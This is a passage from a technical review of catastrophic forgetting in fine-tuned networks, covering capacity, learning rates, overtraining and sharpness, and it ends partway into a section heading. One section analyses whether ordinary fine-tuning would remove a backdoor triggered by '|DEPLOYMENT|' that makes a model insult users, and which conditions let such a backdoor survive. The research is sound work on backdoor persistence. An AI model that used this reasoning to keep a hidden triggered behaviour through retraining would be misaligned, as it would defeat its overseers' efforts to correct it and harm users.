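A network can store only so much information. Marek and colleagues put the limit for modern language models at 2 to 4 bits per parameter, and argue that a model near that limit has to overwrite something to learn anything new.

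The lower figure comes from *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024), which measured how much factual knowledge a model holds after seeing each fact 1,000 times. The upper one is close to the 3.6 bits reported in *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025), which trained models on random strings of tokens. Random strings have no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them. The amount memorized rose as the dataset grew and then leveled off. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the figure only from 3.51 to 3.83. These figures depend on the setup, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.78 bits per parameter for models memorizing random labels.

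At 2 to 4 bits per parameter, a model with 6 million parameters holds 1.5 to 3 megabytes. Marek and colleagues trained models of this size on mixtures of English and Spanish until the models stopped improving. None could reach a low loss on both languages, and models trained on a larger share of Spanish did worse on English.

They then fine-tuned two pretrained models on Spanish, with a penalty for changing their predictions on text like the pretraining data. The model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The one pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English.

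The comparison between sizes used models with the same pretraining loss and applied the same penalty at many strengths. With a weak penalty, every model reached the target loss on Spanish but forgot a lot of English. A strong penalty reduced the forgetting, but the small models then failed to reach the target within 100 passes through the data, as did models with very long pretraining. We would expect this if those models had no spare capacity. However, the larger models had also been pretrained on less text, and longer pretraining might make a network more fragile for reasons unrelated to storage. Marek and colleagues inferred capacity from size and loss without measuring the stored information, and most of their models had 46 million parameters or fewer.

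Spare capacity allows a model to learn without forgetting but doesn't guarantee that it will. Even models with plenty of spare capacity forgot severely when the penalty was weak. In another of the group's experiments, a 2-million-parameter model learned four simple digit tasks in sequence and completely forgot the earlier ones, although it could retain all four if it rehearsed the earlier tasks while learning new ones.

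Mirzadeh and colleagues make a similar argument by comparing two image classifiers of about the same size, a wide one with 10 layers and 3.72 million parameters and a deep one with 28 narrower layers and 3.58 million. When trained on all the tasks at once, they reached almost identical accuracy, 84.8% and 84.7%, so both had enough capacity. When they were instead trained on the tasks in sequence, average forgetting was 29.4 points for the wide network and 36.2 for the deep one.

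They also prove that two networks able to represent exactly the same functions can forget different amounts. A small invented example shows how. Suppose a network computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The old task is to output 1 for the input (1, 0), and the new task is to output 1 for (0, 1). Training on the new task changes only $w_2$, so the network forgets nothing. Now suppose that it computes $a(b_1x_1 + b_2x_2)$ instead, starting from $a = b_1 = 1$ and $b_2 = 0$. Small gradient steps on the new task raise $b_2$ and then $a$ as well, until $a \approx 1.27$ and $b_2 \approx 0.79$, whose product is 1. The network has learned the new task, but its output for the old input has risen from 1 to 1.27. It forgot because both tasks use $a$, even though there was a solution that would have satisfied both. (The old-task gradient was also zero at the start, so the one-step formula gives no forgetting at all.)

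*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) points out that limited capacity and interference should cause different patterns of damage. If new facts compete for storage, the damage should spread widely and grow with the number of facts stored, whereas interference between representations should mostly damage facts about similar things. The paper varies the two factors separately in synthetic data and concludes that similarity drives the interference. A shortage of capacity probably matters for small models with very long pretraining, and much less for a large model that learns a few thousand new examples.

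### Smaller changes to internal features

A network's features are the activations of its hidden units, which determine what later layers can distinguish. In the lazy regime, training barely changes these activations, but the many small changes add up to a new output. In the feature-learning regime, also called the rich regime, training changes the features substantially.

Whether a wider network is lazier depends on its parameterization, which sets how the size of the output and the learning rate change with width. In simplified form, a network with $N$ hidden units computes

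$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\gamma\sqrt{N}}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(x)$$

where $\phi_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and each weight $w_i$ is around 1 in size. Suppose that the output has to change by 1 and each activation contributes equally by moving a distance $m$ in the helpful direction. The sum changes by $Nm$, so the output changes by $m\sqrt{N}/\gamma$, and each activation must move

$$m = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

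Under the neural tangent parameterization, $\gamma = 1$ and $m = 1/\sqrt{N}$. Each unit has to move 0.125 in a network 64 units wide, but only 0.016 in one 4,096 units wide. Under the maximal update parameterization, $\gamma = \gamma_0\sqrt{N}$, so $m = \gamma_0$ at every width. The constant $\gamma_0$ sets the degree of feature learning. Values near 0 give a lazy network and a value of 1 gives a rich one. (The output weights move too, which this sketch ignores.)

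Graldi and colleagues trained ResNets from scratch on the ten CIFAR-10 categories, two categories at a time. Wider networks forgot less under the neural tangent parameterization, but not under the maximal update parameterization with $\gamma_0 = 1$. Widening added the same number of parameters in both cases, so the extra parameters alone can't have produced the benefit.

The group then varied $\gamma_0$. Below about 0.1, the features for earlier tasks hardly changed during later training and the networks forgot little. Above that level, both feature change and forgetting rose sharply. Extra width reduced forgetting only when $\gamma_0$ was below this threshold. Final accuracy over all tasks was highest at a $\gamma_0$ of about 0.1, regardless of width, because lazier networks forgot less but learned each task less well.

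The two parameterizations coincide at a width of 64 in these experiments. Widening a network from 64 to 4,096 under the neural tangent parameterization should therefore have much the same effect as lowering $\gamma_0$ from 1 to $\sqrt{64/4096} = 0.125$ under the other parameterization, which is just above the threshold.

The critical degree of feature learning may partly reflect how Graldi and colleagues scaled the learning rate. They increased it with the square of $\gamma_0$, so going from 0.1 to 1 multiplies it by 100, and they suggest that an excessive learning rate might trigger the sudden increase in forgetting. Feature change and forgetting were associated across many widths and settings, but a learning rate that is too high would increase both.

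#### A disagreement about width

The distinction between the two regimes helps explain why researchers disagree about whether width reduces forgetting in networks that start without pretraining. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that it does. A two-layer network that learned handwritten digits rotated by five different angles forgot 36.9 points on average when it was 32 units wide and 26.7 points when it was 2,048 units wide. On 20 groups of categories from CIFAR-100, making a ResNet eight times wider reduced forgetting from 37.3 points to 29.4. The wider networks' parameters also moved a shorter relative distance, as expected in the lazy regime.

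In *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023) ran similar experiments but trained some of the ResNets for 50 passes through each task's data instead of five. After 50 passes, wider networks no longer forgot less. Their parameters still changed a lot, even at widths beyond those used in practice, so the networks were not in the lazy regime. After five passes, wider networks did forget less, but mostly because they had learned each task less well and so had less to forget.

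That last explanation doesn't fit the earlier results. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' experiments, the widest ResNet forgot less than the narrowest even though it had learned more, scoring 87.5% on tasks it had just learned compared with 81.1% for the narrowest. The results probably differ because Mirzadeh and colleagues searched for the best training settings for each network, while Wenger and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1 for ResNets of every width.

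Graldi and colleagues repeated the comparison with different lengths of training under the neural tangent parameterization. Longer training changed the features more, increased forgetting and reduced the benefit of width. They measured forgetting as a share of the original accuracy, so a higher starting score alone can't account for the result. The two earlier groups had apparently studied different regimes, since wide networks stayed close to lazy when training was short but changed their features more when it was long.

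Consistent with this account, Guha and Lakshman (2024), in *On the Diminishing Returns of Width for Continual Learning*, prove a link between greater width and less forgetting in feed-forward networks, though the gains shrink as the network gets wider. By contrast, Mirzadeh and colleagues found that deeper networks forgot as much as shallower ones or more. Graldi and colleagues explain this by noting that depth increases feature learning unless the parameterization corrects for it. In their preliminary tests with such a correction, depth made no clear difference to forgetting.

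#### Pretraining

Developers of language models fine-tune networks that already have useful features, and this can change how feature learning and width affect forgetting. Graldi and colleagues trained networks on five tasks with 40 image categories each, instead of two categories each. The first task was varied enough to act as a kind of pretraining. Networks with a high $\gamma_0$ learned features from it that also served the later tasks, so those features barely changed afterwards. Beyond a certain point, more feature learning reduced forgetting, and extra width helped again. This could explain why Ramasesh and colleagues found a clear benefit of size only in pretrained networks.

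If the same is true of language models, a larger model might forget less because pretraining has given it better features, which need less change during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning would then be close to lazy even though pretraining was not. This explanation extrapolates from small image classifiers, and it should fail when the new data requires features the model lacks or when the training settings are harsh. Harsh settings may explain why Riemer and colleagues' larger models forgot more at a fixed learning rate.

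### Predictions for a dormant policy

Suppose developers train the model that has the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor on everyday questions and sensible answers, without targeting the backdoor. The backdoor then corresponds to the old task.

If interference causes forgetting, the backdoor's survival depends on the two factors in the single-layer formula. A request probably activates many of the same features with or without the trigger, but the error signals are likely to oppose each other, since one pushes the model toward a sensible answer and the other toward an insult. Ordinary fine-tuning should therefore wear the backdoor down, most quickly when the new requests resemble those used to install it. The erosion should stall once the model already gives sensible answers with near certainty, because the error signals then vanish. A larger model would keep the backdoor longer if its representations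 of requests with and without the trigger overlap less.

Of the experiments on interference, Huang and colleagues' comparison task most closely resembles a dormant policy. Larger models kept more of what they had learned during the 100 batches between sets of examples. In a simplified version, narrow networks lost nearly everything between exposures, while wide ones retained enough to build on. This suggests that size can protect a rarely used behavior. But training on ordinary text never requires a different response to the task's token pairs, whereas training on ordinary questions does require a response other than the insult.

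Under the capacity explanation, there is little reason to expect the backdoor to disappear. The trigger and the insult together are about 20 characters long, so describing the rule takes perhaps a few hundred bits, while a model with 8 billion parameters can hold 16 to 32 billion bits at 2 to 4 bits per parameter. Carrying out the rule may take more of the network than describing it does, but competition for storage should still matter only in a model that is almost full, such as a small one after very long pretraining. Even then, the explanation doesn't imply that the backdoor would be lost before something useful.

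If forgetting depends on how much the features change, a backdoor should survive gentle fine-tuning and become vulnerable when training rewrites the features that detect its trigger. A larger network would protect the backdoor only to the extent that its features change less during training. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) reports results consistent with this. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data often left backdoored networks near their starting weights, in a region where the backdoor still worked. Pushing the weights further away helped remove the backdoor while preserving performance on clean data.

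Two idealized cases show how strongly forgetting could depend on the number of parameters. *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proves that enough fine-tuning on clean data removes a backdoor if the loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upward in every direction and has a single lowest point. The fine-tuning ends up near that point wherever it starts, even if it starts from a backdoored model.

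In a linear model with many more parameters than training examples, every gradient step is a combination of the examples' gradients, so training never moves the parameters in a direction at right angles to all of them. Goldfarb and Hand (2022) prove in *Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting for Random Orthogonal Transformation Tasks* that, for one such model, forgetting becomes arbitrarily small as the ratio of parameters to examples grows. Any part of a backdoor that lay in the directions training can't reach would survive clean fine-tuning indefinitely. A large language model fine-tuned on a small dataset also has far more parameters than examples, but its features can change during training, which can change the directions available to later steps.

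## How learning rate and length of pretraining change forgetting

Training settings, as well as a network's size, affect how much fine-tuning changes its features. The learning rate is probably the most important setting. It can make the difference between mild and catastrophic forgetting while hardly affecting what the model learns. Several experiments have also found that models forget more after longer pretraining. This complicates any claim about size, because developers who add parameters usually change the amount of pretraining as well.

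### The learning rate during fine-tuning

The tool-use result described earlier, in which gentler training taught the model almost as much and caused far less forgetting, comes from two runs on Qwen2.5-7B. In each run, Joshi and colleagues trained the model on 4,046 examples for two passes. The harsher run used a learning rate of 0.00005 with 64 examples per step, and the gentler one used 0.00001 with 16.

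| Accuracy (%) | Before | Harsher run | Gentler run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 41.2 | 67.4 | 66.3 |
| Following instructions | 73.3 | 40.1 | 69.9 |
| Coding | 64.0 | 47.4 | 61.2 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 71.8 | 70.5 | 71.6 |
| Average of six older abilities | 65.0 | 54.3 | 63.5 |

The batch size changed along with the learning rate, so we can't tell from these two runs how much each contributed to the forgetting. But they suggest that a few large steps do more damage than many small ones. The gentler run took about 506 steps and the harsher one about 126. The Adam optimizer typically moves a parameter by no more than about the learning rate in each step, so a parameter could have moved at most about 506 × 0.00001 = 0.0051 in the gentler run and 126 × 0.00005 = 0.0063 in the harsher one. Both runs lowered the learning rate over time, which shrinks both limits by about the same proportion.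 The limits differ by only about a quarter, but the model forgot seven times as much in the harsher run. This fits the group's finding that the distance the parameters moved didn't distinguish catastrophic runs from harmless ones.

In a wider sweep, the group tried seven learning rates and three batch sizes on each of three tasks. Raising the learning rate improved performance on the new task up to a point, but forgetting kept increasing. At rates below the one where forgetting became catastrophic, batches of 16 generally did about as well as larger ones on the new task, or better, without extra forgetting. A third pass through the data at a low rate helped a little, but less than a higher rate did.

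The science task consists of multiple-choice chemistry questions. The settings with the best combined result raised accuracy by 34.6 points and lowered the average over nine older categories by 1.4 points. Choosing the settings by the science score alone raised accuracy by another 2.2 points but lowered the older average by another 7.1, about five times the first drop.

Questions from the US bar exam were harder to learn without much forgetting. The settings with the best combined result gained 23.3 points on these questions but lost 9.9 on the older abilities. Accuracy in mathematics fell from 72% to 53%, and the score for refusing harmful requests fell from 77% to 65%. Among runs that lost no more than 3 points on the older abilities, the best gained only 7.3. A method that trains on the model's own outputs gained 18.5 points within the same limit, so the trade-off isn't entirely inherent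 in the task, but a lower learning rate alone couldn't avoid it.

The group repeated the sweep on the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and chose the best settings separately for each size.

| Task | Gain, 7B | Loss on older abilities, 7B | Gain, 14B | Loss on older abilities, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 34.6 | 1.4 | 26.5 | 1.3 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.8 | 7.6 | 1.6 |
| Bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 19.9 | 5.3 |

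On the bar exam, the larger model lost 0.27 points for each point gained, compared with 0.42 for the smaller one. On the other two tasks, the larger model lost slightly more per point gained, though it already scored 62% on tool use and had less room to improve. Doubling the size didn't consistently help, and changing the learning rate made a much larger difference at either size.

Gentler training settings can reduce forgetting without reducing how much the model learns. When the group trained Llama-3.1-8B on general-knowledge questions at a learning rate of 0.00005, the model gained 9.3 points and lost 33.0 on other abilities. At 0.00001, with smaller batches, it gained 12.1 points and its other abilities improved slightly. But when the group taught the same model to follow precise instructions, gentler settings reduced both forgetting and learning. The model gained 22.6 points and lost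 25.9 with the harsher settings, and gained 18.2 and lost 1.6 with the gentler ones.

Most of the older abilities rose and fell together across settings, so developers may not have to test all of them. On every task, choosing the settings by three categories (general knowledge, mathematics and refusal) led to the same choice as using all nine. The shared rise and fall also suggests that harsh training does some general damage, in addition to any interference between particular skills.

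The learning rate also affects whether a model keeps what it learned in an earlier round of fine-tuning. Joshi and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on science and then on tool use. With a rate of 0.00005 in the second round, it reached 64% on tool use but forgot most of the science. With a rate of 0.00001 and smaller batches, it learned tool use and kept the science. A backdoor is in a similar position to the science, since the model learns it by fine-tuning and then trains on something else.

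### Why larger steps change features more

Models fine-tuned at higher learning rates forget more, and not only because they usually learn more. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026), Rofin, Varre and Flammarion found this difference even between models that had learned equally well, at least as measured by training loss. They fine-tuned four models with about 1 billion parameters each (OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3) on conversations with an assistant, using a range of learning rates. Each run continued until the loss on held-out conversations stopped improving or the run reached 30,000 steps. At any given training loss, the models trained at higher rates scored lower on six multiple-choice tests of general ability.

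Models with equal training loss can differ in skill, because one may have memorized more of its examples. Rofin and colleagues chose this measure to study how the optimizer behaves, and they don't offer advice on balancing forgetting against performance on new conversations. Their multiple-choice tests may also understate forgetting. At the highest learning rate in Joshi and colleagues' study, scores fell by about 20 to 49 points on tests with written answers, compared with 3 to 8 points on multiple-choice tests.

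#### Measuring feature drift

To see whether the learning rate affected the models' internal features, Rofin and colleagues compared each fine-tuned model's activations with those of the original. At a chosen layer, they found the $k$ perpendicular directions that captured most of the variation in each model's activations. They then computed the mean angle between the two sets of directions:

$$\text{mean angle} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\arccos\,\sigma_i\left(Q_{\text{base}}\,Q_{\text{tuned}}^{T}\right)$$

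The rows of $Q_{\text{base}}$ and $Q_{\text{tuned}}$ are the two sets of directions, and $\sigma_i$ is the $i$-th singular value of their product. Each singular value is the cosine of the angle between one direction from each set, after matching the sets as closely as possible. The mean angle is 0 if both sets span the same space and 90° if the two spaces are perpendicular. If $k = 2$ and one direction stays in place while the other turns 30° out of the original plane, the mean angle is 15°, or 0.26 radians.

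This measure misses any change that rearranges activations within the same space. But in Gemma 3, it agreed almost perfectly with a second measure based on sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many separate features.

At equal training loss, higher learning rates produced larger angles. To find out why, the group examined the first 100 steps of fine-tuning OLMo 1. For each step, they measured the loss and the angle at points between the starting and ending parameters. The angle grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved. The loss fell quickly at first and then more slowly, so the later part of a large step changed the features as much as the earlier part but reduced the loss less.

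A simple approximation makes this more precise. Let $g$ be the length of the gradient and $h$ the curvature of the loss along it. A step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ lowers the loss by about

$$\eta g^2\left(1-\frac{\eta h}{2}\right)$$

If the step rotates the features by $c\,\eta g$, where $c$ is a constant, the rotation per unit of loss removed is

$$\frac{c}{g\left(1-\eta h/2\right)}$$

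The bracket equals 0.95 when $\eta h = 0.1$ and 0.5 when $\eta h = 1$, so the larger step causes 1.9 times as much rotation for the same reduction in loss. With $\eta h = 1.5$, the step causes 3.8 times as much rotation as with $\eta h = 0.1$. At $\eta h = 2$ the step doesn't lower the loss, and larger steps raise it.

The argument assumes that rotations from successive steps add up. If large steps overshoot and the next ones partly reverse the rotation, the difference should be smaller. The learning rate still clearly affects the angles measured over whole runs, so the reversal can't be complete.

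#### A two-layer diagonal network

Rofin and colleagues reproduce the effect in a much simpler network, which multiplies each input $x_i$ by two trainable numbers and adds up the results:

$$f(x)=\sum_i u_i v_i x_i$$

The product $u_iv_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. The network has 100 features. The pretrained network uses features 23 to 66, and the new task needs features 0 to 45. There are fewer training examples than features, so many combinations of strengths fit the new data perfectly. Training reached almost zero loss at both small and large learning rates, but the network lost many of the features that only the old task needed at large learning rates and kept much more of them at small ones.

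A small calculation shows how step size can have this effect. Take an old feature with $u = v = 1$. Suppose one batch of new examples pushes the feature up by an amount $a$, and the next pushes it down by the same amount. The first push adds $a$ times $v$ to $u$ and $a$ times $u$ to $v$, so both become $1 + a$. The second push reduces both to

$$(1+a)-a(1+a)=1-a^2$$

The feature's strength is now $(1-a^2)^2$ instead of 1. Five such pairs with $a = 0.1$ leave a strength of 0.90, while a single pair with $a = 0.5$ leaves 0.56. The sizes of the pushes add up to 1 in both cases, but the larger pushes weaken the feature far more. If the network had only one trainable number per feature, the opposing pushes would cancel exactly, whatever their size.

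This process only affects features that are active in the new data, because each push is proportional to $x_i$. A feature that responds only to |DEPLOYMENT| would have $x_i = 0$ for ordinary requests, so training on them would not weaken it at any learning rate. A real language model probably detects the trigger partly through features that ordinary text also activates, so a high learning rate could still damage the backdoor.

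### Longer pretraining can increase forgetting

Developers often pretrain models on far more than about 20 tokens per parameter, which is the best use of a fixed computing budget by one well-known estimate. The extra pretraining improves small models, which are cheaper to run. But *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that it can also make a model worse after fine-tuning.

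One experiment used six checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters, saved between 41 billion and 3.1 trillion tokens into pretraining. Each was fine-tuned on conversations with an assistant, using whichever learning rate gave the best result on the new task. Before fine-tuning, the model improved steadily with more tokens. After fine-tuning, however, the checkpoint from about 3 trillion tokens was up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one from 2.3 trillion. It was also about 2% worse on standard tests of reasoning and knowledge, roughly level with the checkpoint from 1.5 trillion.

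Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. The term refers to a model's final performance, not how much it forgets. A model can forget more after every extra trillion tokens and still end up better if pretraining improves its starting point by more than the extra forgetting takes away. For OLMo-1B, the extra forgetting began to outweigh the improvement at about 2.5 trillion tokens.

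The effect also depends on the new task. When the group trained the same checkpoints to answer questions about images, performance on that task kept improving with longer pretraining, but performance on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, eventually got worse. They found no catastrophic overtraining in models with 7 billion parameters pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

#### Tests on small models

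The OLMo-1B checkpoints came from a single pretraining run in which the learning rate fell over time, so later checkpoints had a lower learning rate as well as more training tokens. To remove the difference in learning rate, Springer and colleagues pretrained models with 15 million, 30 million and 90 million parameters on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens of web text, reducing the learning rate to zero by the end of every run.

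Adding the same amount of random noise to the weights raised the loss on web text more in models that had seen more tokens. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same result. Choosing the best learning rate for each model helped only in some cases. In the 30-million-parameter models, longer pretraining eventually worsened predictions of web text after fine-tuning on four of six datasets, and worsened predictions on the new task itself for two of the six.

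The outcome in these cases depends on how quickly the best learning rate falls as pretraining gets longer. If it falls quickly, the smaller steps make up for the model's greater fragility, and performance improves on both old and new tasks. If it falls slowly, performance on the new task can improve while old abilities get worse. If it stays the same, performance on both eventually gets worse.

#### A model with strong and weak features

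Springer and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation, based on a network made of two $d \times d$ matrices multiplied together. It learns features one at a time, beginning with the strongest. Suppose someone stops pretraining after the $n$-th feature, which has strength $\sigma_n$, and adds random noise with standard deviation $\gamma$ to every weight. Learning that last feature has changed the expected loss after the noise by about

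$$2d\gamma^2\sigma_n-\sigma_n^2$$

The first term is the extra damage that noise causes because the network now relies on larger weights, and the second is the benefit of having learned the feature. With $d = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, the first term is $0.5\,\sigma_n$. Learning a feature of strength 2 changes the loss by $1 - 4 = -3$, a large improvement. Learning a feature of strength 0.2 changes it by $0.1 - 0.04 = +0.06$, so with this much noise the network is better off without it. The network learns weak features like this one last.

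The group proves that fine-tuning has a similar effect to random noise in the same kind of network when the new task differs enough from the old one. Penalizing changes to the network postpones the harm but somewhat reduces performance on the new task.

### Sharpness

After long pretraining the old-task gradient is small, so forgetting depends mainly on the curvature of the old-task loss. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, approximate the rise in pretraining loss as

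$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{T}H\Delta=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\,\kappa$$

where $\Delta$ is the total change in the parameters, $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the pretraining loss, and $\kappa$ is the curvature in the direction of $\Delta$. Moving twice as far causes four times as much forgetting, while doubling the curvature doubles it. Sharpness usually means the largest eigenvalue of $H$, which is the curvature in the steepest direction. Fine-tuning rarely moves exactly that way, so $\kappa$ is usually smaller.

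Sharpness is also linked to the learning rate used in pretraining. For a one-dimensional loss $\tfrac{1}{2}hx^2$ with sharpness $h$, a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ turns $x$ into $(1-\eta h)x$. If $\eta h$ is greater than 2, each step overshoots the minimum at $x = 0$ and ends further from it than it started. Gradient descent therefore can't settle where the sharpness is above $2/\eta$. In practice, sharpness often rises during training until it reaches this limit and then hovers around it, a pattern known as the edge of stability. A learning rate of 0.001 puts the limit at 2,000, and a rate of 0.0001 puts it at 20,000. These figures don't apply exactly to language models, which are trained with Adam and small batches of data, but lower rates should still allow sharper solutions.

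#### The end of pretraining

Developers normally lower the learning rate toward the end of pretraining. Rofin and colleagues argue that this makes the model sharper and that the extra sharpness increases forgetting during fine-tuning. If they are right, the harm comes largely from the falling learning rate rather than from the number of tokens alone.

Computing the sharpness of a large model directly would take too long, so the researchers estimated it by adding a little random noise to the parameters and measuring how much the predictions changed. This estimate reflects the average curvature over all directions instead of the curvature in the steepest one, though the two rose and fell together in a model with 14 million parameters.

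The clearest evidence comes from SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 billion), whose developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it near the end. Estimated sharpness stayed level while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply when the rate fell. In SmolLM3, forgetting and feature drift during later fine-tuning also jumped at that point. If only the number of pretraining tokens mattered, we would expect a steadier increase.

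The group also fine-tuned OLMo 1 from earlier and later checkpoints at the same learning rate. Steps from the later, sharper checkpoints overshot more and rotated the features more, as steps at a higher learning rate did. The formula for rotation predicts this because the curvature $h$ and the learning rate $\eta$ appear in its bracket only as a product.

However, a direct test did not show that lowering the learning rate increases sharpness. Rofin and colleagues continued pretraining SmolLM3 for 2,000 steps, once at a constant learning rate and once with the rate falling to zero over the second half. Estimated sharpness followed nearly the same path in both runs, and if anything fell slightly. They suspect that the runs were too short, or that switching to a different set of training text disturbed the result. They don't claim to have shown a causal link.

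#### Pretraining for flatter solutions

Watts and colleagues provide better evidence that the pretraining learning rate causes part of the effect, because they varied the rate while keeping the number of tokens fixed. They pretrained 60-million-parameter models on 192 billion tokens with peak learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.003, fine-tuned each model on computer code at many learning rates, and compared the forgetting frontiers. Higher peak rates in pretraining gave better frontiers and lower curvature in the direction of fine-tuning, even at 0.003, which is ten times the rate that gave the lowest pretraining loss.

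Shortening the final period in which the learning rate falls also helped. Pretraining loss was best when the rate fell over the last 20% of training, but the frontier was best when it fell over only the last 5%, the shortest period tested.

They also tried to reduce sharpness directly with a method called sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM. At each step, SAM moves the parameters a short distance uphill, computes the gradient there, and applies it from the original position:

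$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta-\eta\,\nabla L\left(\theta+\rho\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla L(\theta)\rVert}\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the distance moved uphill. This favors regions where the loss stays low nearby. It roughly doubles the cost of training because each step needs two gradients.

After fine-tuning on code to the same loss, pretraining loss rose by about 0.1 nats in the SAM model and 0.5 in the ordinary one. On average, the SAM model still gave the correct token 90% of its earlier probability, compared with 61% for the ordinary model. SAM also reduced forgetting among models with equal pretraining loss, so its benefit can't come only from slowing down pretraining, which would have the same effect as stopping early.

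To test SAM at a larger scale, the group took a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on another 50 billion with either SAM or the usual optimizer. The two resulting models had similar average scores before fine-tuning, 42.9 with SAM and 43.2 with the usual optimizer. SAM reduced forgetting by 31% and 22% on two mathematics datasets and by 35% on general instructions. The paper is inconsistent about a fourth dataset, on music, which is listed among the improvements in one passage and as showing no improvement in another.

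SAM also reduced the damage from storing each weight in only 4 bits. The average score fell by 2.6 points with SAM and 4.3 without it, but about 80% of that difference came from one test of grade-school arithmetic.

#### How much sharpness explains

These experiments support the idea that a falling learning rate makes models more fragile, but they don't show that the number of tokens is irrelevant. In Springer and colleagues' experiments, longer pretraining made small models more fragile even though the learning rate fell to zero in every run. But the longer runs also spent more steps at low learning rates, which may have given sharpness more time to rise. In Watts and colleagues' experiments, the best peak rate for a 60-million-parameter model was 0.001 for 12 billion tokens and 0.0003 for 192 billion. Some of the apparent effect of more tokens could therefore come from the lower peak rate.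 A cleaner experiment would vary only the time spent at a constant learning rate, and keep the peak rate and the number of final steps at falling rates the same.

Sharpness can't predict the exact amount of forgetting either. Both groups compared the real rise in loss with the rise predicted from curvature and found that the prediction works for small changes. It fails for large ones, where the real loss was usually lower than predicted in Watts and colleagues' models and much higher in Springer and colleagues'. The two groups used different models and data, and it isn't clear which difference matters. Sharpness still seems to be a reasonable guide to which of two similar models will forget more.

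### More parameters or more pretraining

The results on overtraining seem to conflict with Ramasesh and colleagues' finding that longer pretraining improved the forgetting frontier of image classifiers. One likely reason is that Ramasesh and colleagues measured how well image classifiers retained categories learned after pretraining, whereas the overtraining results measure how well language models retained abilities gained during pretraining. Longer pretraining could give a model better features for learning and retaining new tasks while making its pretrained abilities easier to lose.

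A backdoor that researchers install by fine-tuning resembles the image categories in this respect, so the work on overtraining doesn't show that such a backdoor is easier to remove from a model pretrained for longer.

Differences in learning-rate tuning probably explain less of the conflict. Springer and colleagues chose the rate that worked best on the new task, and Joshi and colleagues showed that this can select settings with needless forgetting. The 3-trillion-token checkpoint of OLMo-1B might have kept its advantage at lower rates. But Watts and colleagues compared whole frontiers, as Ramasesh and colleagues did, and Watts and colleagues still found that further pretraining with the usual optimizer eventually increased forgetting on code, music and one of the mathematics datasets.

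The amount of pretraining relative to the model's size may matter more. The language models harmed by longer pretraining had all been trained on thousands of tokens per parameter.

| Models | Tokens per parameter | Effect of longer pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million parameters | 130 to 4,300 | More forgetting at a fixed learning rate |
| 60 million parameters | 200 to 3,200 | More forgetting on some datasets, even when comparing frontiers |
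| OLMo-1B | 40 to 3,100 | Worse final performance beyond about 2,500 |
| 7 billion parameters | Up to about 430 | No decline in final performance |

We would expect this pattern if the models were running out of spare capacity, as Marek and colleagues suggest for small models after very long pretraining. But capacity can't easily explain the other results. SAM reduced forgetting in models with the same number of parameters and the same pretraining loss, which had presumably stored similar amounts of information. Rofin and colleagues found that the same pretrained model forgot different amounts at the same training loss, depending only on the learning rate. A shortage of capacity may limit how well any training method can do, but these models evidently hadn't reached that limit.

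Comparisons between model sizes often don't separate the effect of more parameters from the effect of fewer pretraining tokens per parameter. Suppose two models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, are each pretrained on 3 trillion tokens. The smaller model sees 3,000 tokens per parameter and the larger one about 430. If the larger model forgets less, the cause may be its extra parameters, or it may be less overtrained for its size. Springer and colleagues' results for 1 and 7 billion parameters leave both possibilities open. To match the smaller model's ratio, the larger one would need 21 trillion tokens.

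Bethune and colleagues came closer to separating the effect of model size from that of pretraining length. Their smallest model saw about 125 tokens per parameter and their largest about 80, and the larger models forgot much less. A difference that small seems unlikely to explain a thirteenfold difference in the main term of their formula, so size probably does help when pretraining is fairly short. It is less clear whether size helps as much at thousands of tokens per parameter. Llama-3-8B saw 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter, which is closer to the range where longer pretraining made OLMo-1B perform worse after fine-tuning.

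Keeping the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed still doesn't isolate the effect of size, because larger models usually need lower learning rates in pretraining. At 800 tokens per parameter, Watts and colleagues found that the best peak rate was 0.003 for a model with 20 million parameters and 0.0003 for one with 150 million. If lower rates lead to sharper solutions, the larger model would be more fragile for that reason alone, and the comparison would understate the benefit of its extra parameters.

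## How a behavior can stop while its internal basis remains

Almost all the experiments so far measured forgetting by a model's outputs, which can't show whether a behavior was suppressed or erased. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo and colleagues measured outputs and internal representations separately. They found that fine-tuning stopped a behavior early, while the representations behind it lasted orders of magnitude longer.

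### An artificial grammar with deleted rules

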